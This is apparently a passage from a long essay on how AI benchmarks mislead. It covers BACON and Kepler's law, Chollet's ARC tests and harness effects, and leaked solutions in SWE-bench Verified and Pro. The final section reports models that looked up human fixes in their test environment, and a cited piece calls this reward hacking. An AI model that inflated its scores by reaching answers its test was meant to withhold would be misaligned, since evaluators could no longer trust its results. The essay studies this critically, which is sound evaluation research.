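D and P increase together, so BACON applies its second rule and computes their ratio, D/P. This ratio decreases as D increases, so BACON applies the third rule and multiplies D/P by D, which gives D²/P. (Multiplying by P would only give D back.) D²/P increases while D/P decreases, so BACON applies the third rule again and multiplies them to get D³/P². This value is the same for all four planets to within one part in ten thousand, so BACON applies the first rule and proposes as a law that D³/P² is constant.

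The program gets there in three steps, and nothing in its rules mentions planets or cubes. But people had already made several choices before it ran:

- **The variables.** Someone had picked out the average distance from the Sun and the period, and had left out the planets' sizes, colours and brightness.
- **The data.** The figures are clean. Measurements always contain some error, so someone also has to decide how close two values must be to count as the same. Suppose the program accepted any values within 10% of their average and saw only Venus and the Earth. It would stop at D/P, where the values are 1.176 and 1.000, and report a false law.
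- **The form of the law.** The two rules about trends can only multiply and divide. Kepler's law consists of nothing else, so it lies within easy reach. A law that required adding two quantities would be beyond them.

Langley reports that the same program, BACON, also rediscovered versions of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and Galileo's laws for the pendulum and constant acceleration. It could run and relate several experiments, and it could detect and ignore irrelevant variables, so its makers did not always have to give it exactly the right ones. This is much better evidence of a general method than Kepler's law alone would be.

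However, all of these laws involve only multiplying and dividing quantities or their powers, so they test the program on the kind of law it was built to find. Black's law, which gives the final temperature when two bodies at different temperatures come together, also involves sums. In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon relied on an expectation that the law would be symmetrical to rediscover it. They also describe another approach, which assumes that something is conserved and separates quantities that add up when bodies combine, such as mass, from those that do not, such as temperature. These ideas all make the search much shorter, and they came from people who knew some physics.

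### Who prepares the table

In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) treated the search through formulas as the less interesting part of discovery. They thought the central part was high-level perception, the process by which people organise a chaotic mass of information into concepts they can reason with. They criticised BACON, among other programs, for skipping this process, because it began with representations that people had coded by hand.

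Column D in the table above lists each planet's distance from the Sun, which nobody can observe directly. Astronomers of Kepler's time recorded where each planet appeared against the stars, as seen from a moving Earth. To turn those positions into distances, they had to believe that the planets go round the Sun and then do a lot of geometry. None of BACON's three rules would help with that work.

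Chalmers and colleagues reject the possible defence that BACON models one stage of discovery and that another program could prepare the table. They argue that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle, so no separate "representation module" could supply finished representations. They say people keep revising how they see a problem while they work on it.

Simon's side had experimental evidence. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 students the planets' distances and periods without telling them what the numbers represented. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close. The students mostly searched among possible formulas, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's.

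The experiment is good evidence that the makers had left BACON something to do. If the prepared table made the law obvious, more than four of the 14 students should have found it. The experiment also supports the claim that BACON's rules resemble something people do. But the students started from the same two columns as the program, so their success can't show how anyone comes to have those columns, which is what Chalmers and colleagues were asking about.

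In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) lists inventing new representations as a separate task from finding the laws hidden in data. He held that all such tasks appear to use the same general kinds of problem solving as choosing a move in chess. That may be right, but BACON is evidence about only one of these tasks, finding laws in data.

Kepler already had rough distances and periods for the planets when he published his first book in 1596, and he tried to relate them there, but he found the third law only in 1618. Having both quantities was not enough, which suggests that Simon was right to treat the search for a formula as real work. Yet four students found the law in a laboratory. One difference is that they were given just two columns of numbers and asked to relate them. Kepler had to choose this question from the many one might ask about the planets, with no assurance that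 it had a simple answer.

I think Chalmers and colleagues are right that BACON did not do most of what Kepler did. Their claim that representing data cannot be separated from finding laws in it is less convincing for useful programs, since BACON's makers did separate the two and the program still found laws. A chemist with a clean table of pressures, volumes and temperatures could use BACON more or less as it stands, but an astronomer with a notebook of planetary positions would first need someone to convert them into distances from the Sun.

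## ARC, a puzzle test designed against built-in answers and practice

The dispute over BACON was about how much of the work its makers had done before the program ran. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought the same question applied to nearly every test of AI. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by writing knowledge of the task into it or by training it on unlimited examples. Either method raises the score but makes it less informative about how the system would do on something new.

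Chollet also built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a test made of small puzzles with coloured grids. He hoped that built-in answers and practice would be of little help on it. AI systems did badly on it for years, and as they improved, the ARC Prize foundation, which now runs the tests, released harder versions. By December 2026 the best systems scored above 95% on all three versions, though on the newest one only with a particular test setup.

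### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet contrasts two old ideas of what AI is for. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, said in 1968 that it was about making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. The other idea, which Chollet takes from a paraphrase of John McCarthy, is about making machines do tasks they "have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Researchers mostly tested machines on Minsky's kind of task, and chess was an older test of this kind. Chollet objects that skill at such tasks is a sign of wider ability in a person but not in a machine such as the chess computer Deep Blue.

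He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Without its technical detail, the formula is:

*intelligence = the average, over a scope of tasks, of value × difficulty of generalization ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)*

- **Scope of tasks** is the set of tasks over which we take the average, with more weight for those we value more. A system has no single level of intelligence on this definition, only a level for a given scope.
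- **Prior knowledge** is how much of a solution the system already contains when it starts on a task.
- **Experience** is how much relevant new information it receives while learning. Another copy of an example it has fully absorbed adds nothing.
- **Difficulty of generalization** is how far the test goes beyond the practice material. If the simplest rule that fits the practice material also solves the test, the difficulty is zero.

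Suppose two programs learn a new card game, and each wins 80% of its test games, which use a slightly different deck. Experts wrote strategy tips into the first program, and it played a million practice games. The second started with only the rules and played fifty. In invented units, the first had 8 of prior knowledge and 12 of experience, the second had 1 and 3, and the difficulty is 10 for both. Dividing difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience gives 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 for the first program and 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 for the second. By this measure, the second program is five times as intelligent on this task, although an ordinary test would show a tie.

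If the test games had been the same as the practice games, the difficulty and both results would have been zero. Under this definition, a system gets no credit for answering contaminated test items.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula, because it measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and mathematicians have proved that no procedure can find this length in every case. Even roughly estimating the formula's value for a language model would be hard, because someone would have to work out how much of the model's vast training text is relevant to the task. Instead of using the formula, ARC mostly scores systems by the percentage of puzzles they solve, and its designers try to limit the role of prior knowledge and experience through their choice of puzzles. If they fail, a high ARC score measures only skill.

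People who use AI may also object that skill is what they want. A firm that needs contracts translated has no reason to care whether the system learned from a thousand sentences or a billion. Chollet accepts this when a system's only purpose is to do a task exactly as specified. He thinks efficient learning matters when a system will meet situations its makers did not plan for, as with self-driving cars and personal assistants. That seems right, but it means a buyer with one well-defined job can ignore his measure.

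ARC's scope is also open to dispute. In *ARC-AGI Series* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), the ARC Prize foundation calls its tests "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence". Grid puzzles can't support so large a claim, because a system could learn chemistry very quickly but be hopeless with coloured grids, and ARC would not detect that ability.

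### How an ARC puzzle works

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually two to six. In each pair, the same unknown rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce its output, with every square correct. The grids have at most 30 squares on a side and use ten colours. A simple puzzle might go like this:

1. The first input has a blue bar of three squares on the left and a single red square on the right. In the output, only the blue bar remains. The rule could be "remove red", "keep the shape on the left" or "keep the biggest shape".
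2. The second input has a red block of four squares on the left and a blue pair on the right. The red block remains, so the rule is not "remove red".
3. The third input has a small green shape on the left and a big blue one on the right. The blue shape remains, so the rule is not "keep the shape on the left".
4. The test input has three shapes in yellow, grey and orange. The solver should keep the biggest and delete the other two, even though none of these colours appeared in the examples.

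Someone who had never seen an ARC puzzle could do this with the idea of a separate object and a sense of size. The designers try to assume only this kind of "core knowledge", which people are born with or pick up very early with little teaching. They leave out language and anything else that depends on culture. ARC Prize explains that if a system has task-specific knowledge that people lack, its score measures how cleverly the developer encoded that knowledge.

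Two other safeguards limit the benefit of practice. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so a memorised rule is of limited use. ARC Prize also keeps some puzzles out of public view. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set, so those puzzles pass through the companies' computers. It uses a fully private set for contest entries that run without an internet connection. The foundation announces record scores only on these two sets, according to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

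The foundation also tests the puzzles on people. Two people tried the private puzzles of the first version. They scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. The foundation can therefore say that people solve 100% of the puzzles, but an average person would not necessarily score 100%.

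These precautions protect individual puzzles much better than they protect the format. Developers can train on the public puzzles and write thousands more like them. Fodor compared this kind of practice to coaching for an IQ test, and it can happen even if no hidden puzzle leaks.

### From hand-written rules to o3

Johan Sokrates Wind won the first contest, in 2020, with a program that had plenty of built-in knowledge. He wrote a library of grid transformations, such as cropping, reflecting and recolouring, and the program searched for combinations that reproduced the examples. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Much like Lenat with AM's rules, Wind had worked out in advance which kinds of step would be useful, though he had not seen the hidden puzzles and so had not stored their answers.

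People still build such programs. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes one with built-in pattern-matchers and no neural network. The program scored 13.33% on public puzzles from ARC's second version, for a fraction of a cent in total. A related program of theirs recovered known equations from noisy measurements, which suggests that the approach can work beyond grid puzzles.

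On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced on its *Blog* a "breakthrough high score" by OpenAI's model o3. The model solved 75.7% of the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained this version on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allow this, since those puzzles are meant for practice and were not in the test. But ARC Prize had no score for the model without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

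The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC puzzles. The model was also smaller than the earlier version, so practice may account for only part of the difference in scores.

A later experiment shows how well a model can score through practice alone. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model that Cognizant researchers trained from scratch using only ARC data. It has only 75 million adjustable numbers, while large language models have billions. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, roughly matching o3's lower score, though on a different set of puzzles.

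This case illustrates Chollet's argument. The small model scored about as well as o3, but it cannot hold a conversation or write a program. Its designers also built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into it. On the second version of ARC, the same approach scored only about 17%. A score of 76% on the first version is therefore compatible with a very narrow ability, and o3's score alone could not show that it had a broader one.

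### ARC-AGI-2 and the return of high scores

ARC Prize announced the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It has the same format but harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. In May 2025 the best AI systems solved about 3% of them. This could mean that o3 had learned something specific to the first set, or only that the new puzzles were much harder. Tests of language models on random chessboards left the same uncertainty.

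Scores later rose sharply. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03%. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI reported 95.0% for its GPT-6 Astra that September, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

Leaked puzzles are unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-6's score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and that three other teams passed 85%. Their programs can run offline, and the private set does not go to outside companies. These systems are different from GPT-6, but Chen's result shows that a system can score above 90% without having seen the puzzles.

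ARC Prize (2025) attributes part of the rise to "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and revises it repeatedly. ARC suits this method because a system can test a proposed rule on each puzzle's examples, where the rule must turn every input into the right output. The system can therefore reject most wrong rules before it answers. Many problems outside ARC have no such check, so success on ARC may not carry over to them.

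There is also some evidence of practice. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, says that models used the correct ARC colours without anyone mentioning them. Language models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and the colours are for human readers. A model that knows which digit stands for green was almost certainly trained on ARC material. This shows familiarity with the format, but it does not show familiarity with the hidden puzzles or how many points the familiarity added.

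In the foundation's results table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% and 2.82%. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, these models should have done better when the format changed. The gap shows that their skill on ARC-AGI-2 was narrower than "general intelligence" suggests. It does not prove that the skill came only from practice, because ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and a long memory, and its scoring is harsh.

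### ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of simple two-dimensional games. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or even the goal. The player has to try things, notice what happens and work out how to finish each level.

According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where a human took 10 gets 1% for the level, and one that takes 20 gets 25%. Beating the human earns no bonus. The Decoder reports that the human standard is the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize's later account uses the median player who finished the level, which is easier to match.

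This comes closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier versions did, because each action gives the player new experience. But the score covers only part of the denominator in his formula, because it leaves out everything the model learned before the game began and all the computing it does between actions.

At launch, no leading model reached 1%. ARC Prize later put the best launch result at 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how scores rose on the semi-private games, with one score column for each of two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test.

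| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump to better reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. There is no proof that it did, and Anthropic has not explained the gain.

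Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Witness, provides some outside evidence. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have had the idea before it started playing. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that kind of game. Witness is one person's test, but its results are a reason to attribute some of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 to practice.

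Tufa Labs won the contest for smaller systems with 72.56%, according to Faisal. ARC Prize (2026) describes the team's entry from earlier in the year as a small open-source language model that treats each game as a programming problem, writing and running Python code as it plays. A team that prepares for this kind of game can evidently get a high score without one of the largest models.

### What the harness contributes

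A harness can contain knowledge of the test. In an experiment with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained the strategy for the known game, so the answer was built in, as it was in the quiz toy's wiring. ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who prepared it.

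In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complains that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest of these once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with "compaction", which summarises older material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

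These are the settings OpenAI uses in its own products, and they contain nothing about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted the distinction. He allows general settings that are open to all of a company's customers, provided the company reports them and the cost, but he rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

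ARC Prize now publishes results from two setups. In its standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the "Provider Adapter", the provider's software preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness is for comparing models on equal terms, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using that harness. The adapter shows what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it.

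Both scores are fair for their own purpose. Users of OpenAI's products get the better memory, so 99.9% is a reasonable measure of how well Astra would handle such games for them. The 62.7% measures how well it does when it has to decide for itself what to write down. A person who could reason but had no working memory would also do badly at these games.

The effect is still surprisingly large. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness at maximum effort. If that setting really switches off private reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, and most of the improvement must have come from a fuller record of the game. On the standard harness, Astra also did better with reasoning off (35.2%) than on low (17.5%). Because the harness and reasoning setting can change scores this much, it is risky to treat a single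 score as a property of the model.

They also make misleading comparisons easy. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people, including its own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. OpenAI's claim that Sol beat Opus 5 has a similar problem, because Sol's 38.3% is from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% is from the semi-private ones. The public games are easier. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them and 1.4% on the semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

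On the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. The adapter cannot explain that rise, so the model itself must have become much better at these games. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since OpenAI also had months to study the format. But Astra could not have solved the semi-private games with a hand-made strategy for a known game. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, although the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient.

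OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the 99.9% as the top of the scale and as effectively human-level performance on the benchmark. ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. ARC Prize's more cautious reading fits the evidence better, particularly because nobody has published a test of Astra like the one Ning gave Opus 5.

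Since September, the leading models have scored so close to 100% with the adapter that the test can no longer separate them. On the standard harness, their scores are still well apart and the order is different, with Claude Fable 5.2 about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of known ones.

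## SWE-bench Verified, a coding test whose solutions had leaked

SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the best-known test of AI programming. In it, a language model must fix 500 real bugs in well-known programs. ARC Prize protects its tests by keeping puzzles private, but all of SWE-bench Verified's material is public, including the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had assembled the test, stopped reporting scores on it because many items were faulty and the leading models had seen some of the answers. Other studies suggest that this exposure added several points to the scores of good models, though most of their passes probably did not depend on it.

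### How a bug report becomes a test item

Many programmers work in public on the website GitHub. Each project there has a repository, which holds its code and a record of every change. Anyone can post an "issue", such as a bug report, and anyone with a fix can submit it for the project's maintainers to accept. SWE-bench's makers turned such episodes from 12 projects into test items:

1. They picked an issue that somebody had already fixed. One comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites, which wrongly accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break.
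2. They copied the project's code as it stood just before the fix. The model gets this code and the text of the issue.
3. They held back the human fix, known as the gold patch. In the Django case, it changed the end of a search pattern in two places.
4. They also held back the project's own tests, which are short programs that check what the code does. Some fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone. Others pass both before and after, and show whether the fix broke anything else.
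5. They run all these tests on the model's version of the code. The model passes the item only if every test passes.

The first SWE-bench, from 2023, had 2,294 items, and many were unfair because some tests rejected correct fixes and some descriptions were too vague to act on. OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the items, three engineers to each, and kept 500 (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It published these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, called it one of the best public tests of its kind, but limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

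Familiar projects are a problem because developers train models on them. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched for the benchmark's material in The Stack v2, a huge public collection of code for training models, and found all 12 projects and 78.9% of the human fixes. This happens without anyone copying the benchmark, because people who collect code for training usually take each project's latest version, which already contains the fix.

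### The 138 problems OpenAI checked

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the test. It had at least six experienced engineers independently review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked every reported flaw. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

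In 35.5% of the 138 items, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, the tests for one item load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. A model that fixes the bug but gives its function a different name fails these tests.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the description. For example, one human fix in SymPy, a mathematics program, dealt with three issues. The item describes only one of them but tests all three, so models often followed the description and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

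The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that had given o3 trouble. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If none of them could be passed honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, barely above the record at the time. Most further gains would then have to come from the faulty problems.

### The `edit_only` item

OpenAI's own model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them comes from Django, and its hidden tests require a new setting named `edit_only`. The description does not explicitly ask for a setting of that name.

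GPT-5.2 got the name right. In its written reasoning, it noted that Django had an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It reasoned that the code it was given might be older than that, so it decided to add the parameter itself. Django did introduce `edit_only` in version 4.1. OpenAI concluded that the model knew Django's release notes, which list the changes in each version.

Knowing Django well is a real advantage that the model keeps when people use it. But when a programmer brings it an unsolved bug, no release notes describe the fix yet. The name was therefore leaked information, even if GPT-5.2 had never seen a page about SWE-bench.

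A pass on an almost impossible item is much stronger evidence of a leak than a pass on an ordinary one. Teachers who suspect copying look for two pupils with the same odd mistake, because honest pupils often give the same correct answers. Similarly, a model is unlikely to produce an arbitrary name from the fix unless it has seen the fix. Suppose it would get the name right 2% of the time without a leak and 80% of the time with one. A pass is then 40 times as likely with a leak. On an ordinary item, a good model might pass 80% of the time without a leak and 90% with one, so a pass is weak evidence either way.

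Some of the 31 passes may not have depended on leaked solutions. OpenAI says the `edit_only` name was not explicitly required, so the wording could still have hinted at it, and acknowledges that some models might create `get_annotation` unprompted. The problems it selected also included some that o3 occasionally solved. In the `edit_only` case, the model's reasoning is better evidence of a leak than the pass itself, because it mentions a version number that a lucky guess at the name would not explain.

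The leak may even have prevented an unfair failure. If GPT-5.2 could have written a good fix under another name, it had the ability the item was meant to test, and it needed the leaked name only because the test was bad. The pass would then correctly reflect its ability to fix that kind of bug, even though it would be misleading about the information it already had.

### What three models could recite

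OpenAI next checked how widespread the leak was. For each of the 500 items, it had GPT-5 question the chat version of OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the item's description, the human fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw details out of each model and could change its approach after each reply. A separate model judged how much item-specific information each reply added to the conversation. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

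All three models reproduced something, and the published examples differ in how much they prove:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the item's identification number, for the Django username bug. It produced details of the description word for word, along with the new search pattern and the line numbers of the change.
- **GPT-5.2** received the number of another Django item and part of a sentence from its description, which concerned a needless database query during login. It named the right file and method and wrote out the new condition that the human fix had added.
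- **Claude Opus 4.5** received the number of an item from Astropy, an astronomy program, and a short account of the issue. It named the file and function, and quoted a comment and four lines of code exactly.

Gemini's answer is the hardest to explain without a leak, because a model can't work out an answer from an identification number. GPT-5.2's answer is less exact than OpenAI suggests. The condition is right, but the model placed it two lines too early, where it would reject users of any website that identifies people by something other than the standard username field. The human fix deleted Claude's four lines, so they were in the old version of the code, which a model receives during the test anyway. Claude clearly remembered Astropy's code and picked out the right lines, but the request already described what the fix was meant to stop.

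OpenAI reported that every model it tested had seen at least some of the 500 items, but it did not publish how many items gave strong evidence of a leak. It also had a commercial interest in retiring the test, because its rivals were ahead on it. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found that Claude Opus 4.5 was first on the benchmark's own leaderboard that month and Gemini 3 Flash was second. OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5.2, was sixth, although its strongest coding model was not listed. OpenAI based its call to retire the test on a method it had designed and examples it had chosen. In its favour, it described the leak in its own model first, and university researchers have since found similar signs in other models.

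### How many points the leak was worth

A model that can recite a fix may have been able to solve the problem without it, or may fail to use it during the test. Wu and colleagues looked at 30 items whose fixes the leading systems had probably seen but consistently failed to produce. In 16 of them, the systems had changed the wrong part of the code. The number of fixes a model remembers is therefore a poor guide to how many extra points it gains from them.

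It is hard to measure how much a model remembers, because some correct answers may be good guesses. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), experts showed four models the description of each item piece by piece and looked for details that the models had not yet been given. Every model showed signs of a leak on more than 65% of the items, and recalled the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is stronger evidence of memorization, because the higher one includes items where the model only named the right file or function, which a good programmer can sometimes infer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment that accounted for such guesses. Models named the file that needed changing on up to 76% of SWE-bench items, but also on up to 53% of items from other projects.

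One way to estimate how many points the leaked solutions added is to remove the items that a model has probably seen. Wu and colleagues did this for the ten best entries on the leaderboard as of October 2025. For most of them, 174 of the 500 items remained. The top entry fell about 4 points, from 78.8% to 74.7%, and the one that lost most fell about 8, from 70.4% to 62.1%. The remaining items may also be harder for other reasons, since programmers later rewrote or removed the original fix for many of them.

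The researchers also report that the loss grows with difficulty and exceeds 20% of the original score on items that would take a person one to four hours. That result is based on very few items. A typical entry went from passing 14 of 42 items to passing 6 of 25, and two more passes would have nearly closed the gap.

Wu and colleagues found a much clearer trend over time. The best entry for a model from 2023 lost 42.5% of its score when they removed the suspect items, while one from 2025 lost 5.2%. OpenAI had concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen. That is plausible for the last few points below the ceiling, but the earlier rise must have come mostly from models getting better at fixing bugs.

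Chen and colleagues kept the items and disguised the projects instead. They reworded the descriptions, reordered the code, rewrote the parts near the bug without changing what they did, and consistently replaced the project's own names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The bugs and the tests stayed the same. They ran four models on both versions:

| Model | Original | Disguised | Loss in points |
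|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini figures come from the 300 items with the strongest signs of a leak, so its performance might drop less on the whole set. Changing the names caused most of the drop, and rewording the description caused almost none of it.

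The disguise might make the work harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues also disguised 110 newer items, created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. That is too few to rule out a modest loss, but the number of steps it took provides further evidence. The disguise made GPT-5.4-mini take 8% more steps on the new items, compared with 76% more on the old ones. Most of the extra steps on the old items were spent finding its way around the code.

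Even so, leaked answers may not account for the whole loss. A model that knows Django well will be quicker at any Django bug, including one that nobody has fixed yet. That knowledge helps people who work on Django but not a company with private code, so the original score is a better guide for the first group and the disguised score for the second. To isolate the effect of the leaked answers, researchers have to give them to one copy of a model and not to another.

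The harness can also produce differences of this size. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A lead of a few points on this benchmark would therefore be weak evidence of greater ability even if no solutions had leaked.

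Developers can also exclude test items that a model may have memorised. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened three SWE-bench tests for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the flagged items from its headline figures. *SWE Atlas* also compared models' successful answers on its own benchmark with the human ones, and found them too different to have been copied word for word. Such a comparison can miss cases where a model remembers the idea of a fix but writes different code.

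### SWE-bench Pro, the replacement

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. The test's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had found some leaked material in SWE-bench Pro too, but less of it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

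The best score on the new test's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken, and on 8 July 2026 it withdrew its recommendation of the test.

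Some of these faults lower scores, such as tests that require details missing from the description. Weak tests raise scores because they let incomplete fixes pass. The human reviewers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks.

Models evidently passed many tasks that the reviewers considered broken. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests could account for 69 of these. For the other 36 or more, either the model knew or guessed requirements that it had not been given, or the reviewers were too quick to call a task broken. We cannot tell which from OpenAI's figures, so they do not show that the rise to 80.3% came from leaks.

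OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol that same week, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes, so its timing again invites suspicion, but others have confirmed that the benchmark needed repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision in which 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking tasks that AI auditors had flagged. The revisers discarded 89 of the 731 tasks and repaired 391 of the 642 they kept.

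Even with better tests, passing would not mean that a fix is good. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed fixes by five Claude and GPT models. The fixes had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but the maintainers would not have accepted many of them. A human programmer's fix has to satisfy maintainers as well as pass the tests.

### Fixes that models looked up during the test

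A model that never saw a fix in training can still find it during the test if the test environment contains it. In early 2026 IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder reports that the test environment included the projects' later history, with the human fixes, and that the model had read them. Its makers reran the test in a corrected environment, and the score fell from 81.4% to 76.2%, according to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, so access to the fixes had added about 5 points.

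The effect was larger for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when he restricted internet access and removed the projects' history. He made both changes at once, so the 14.1-point drop can't be attributed to the internet restriction alone. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a competing coding model, Composer 2.5, but his results don't favor that model. Its score fell further under the same restrictions, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

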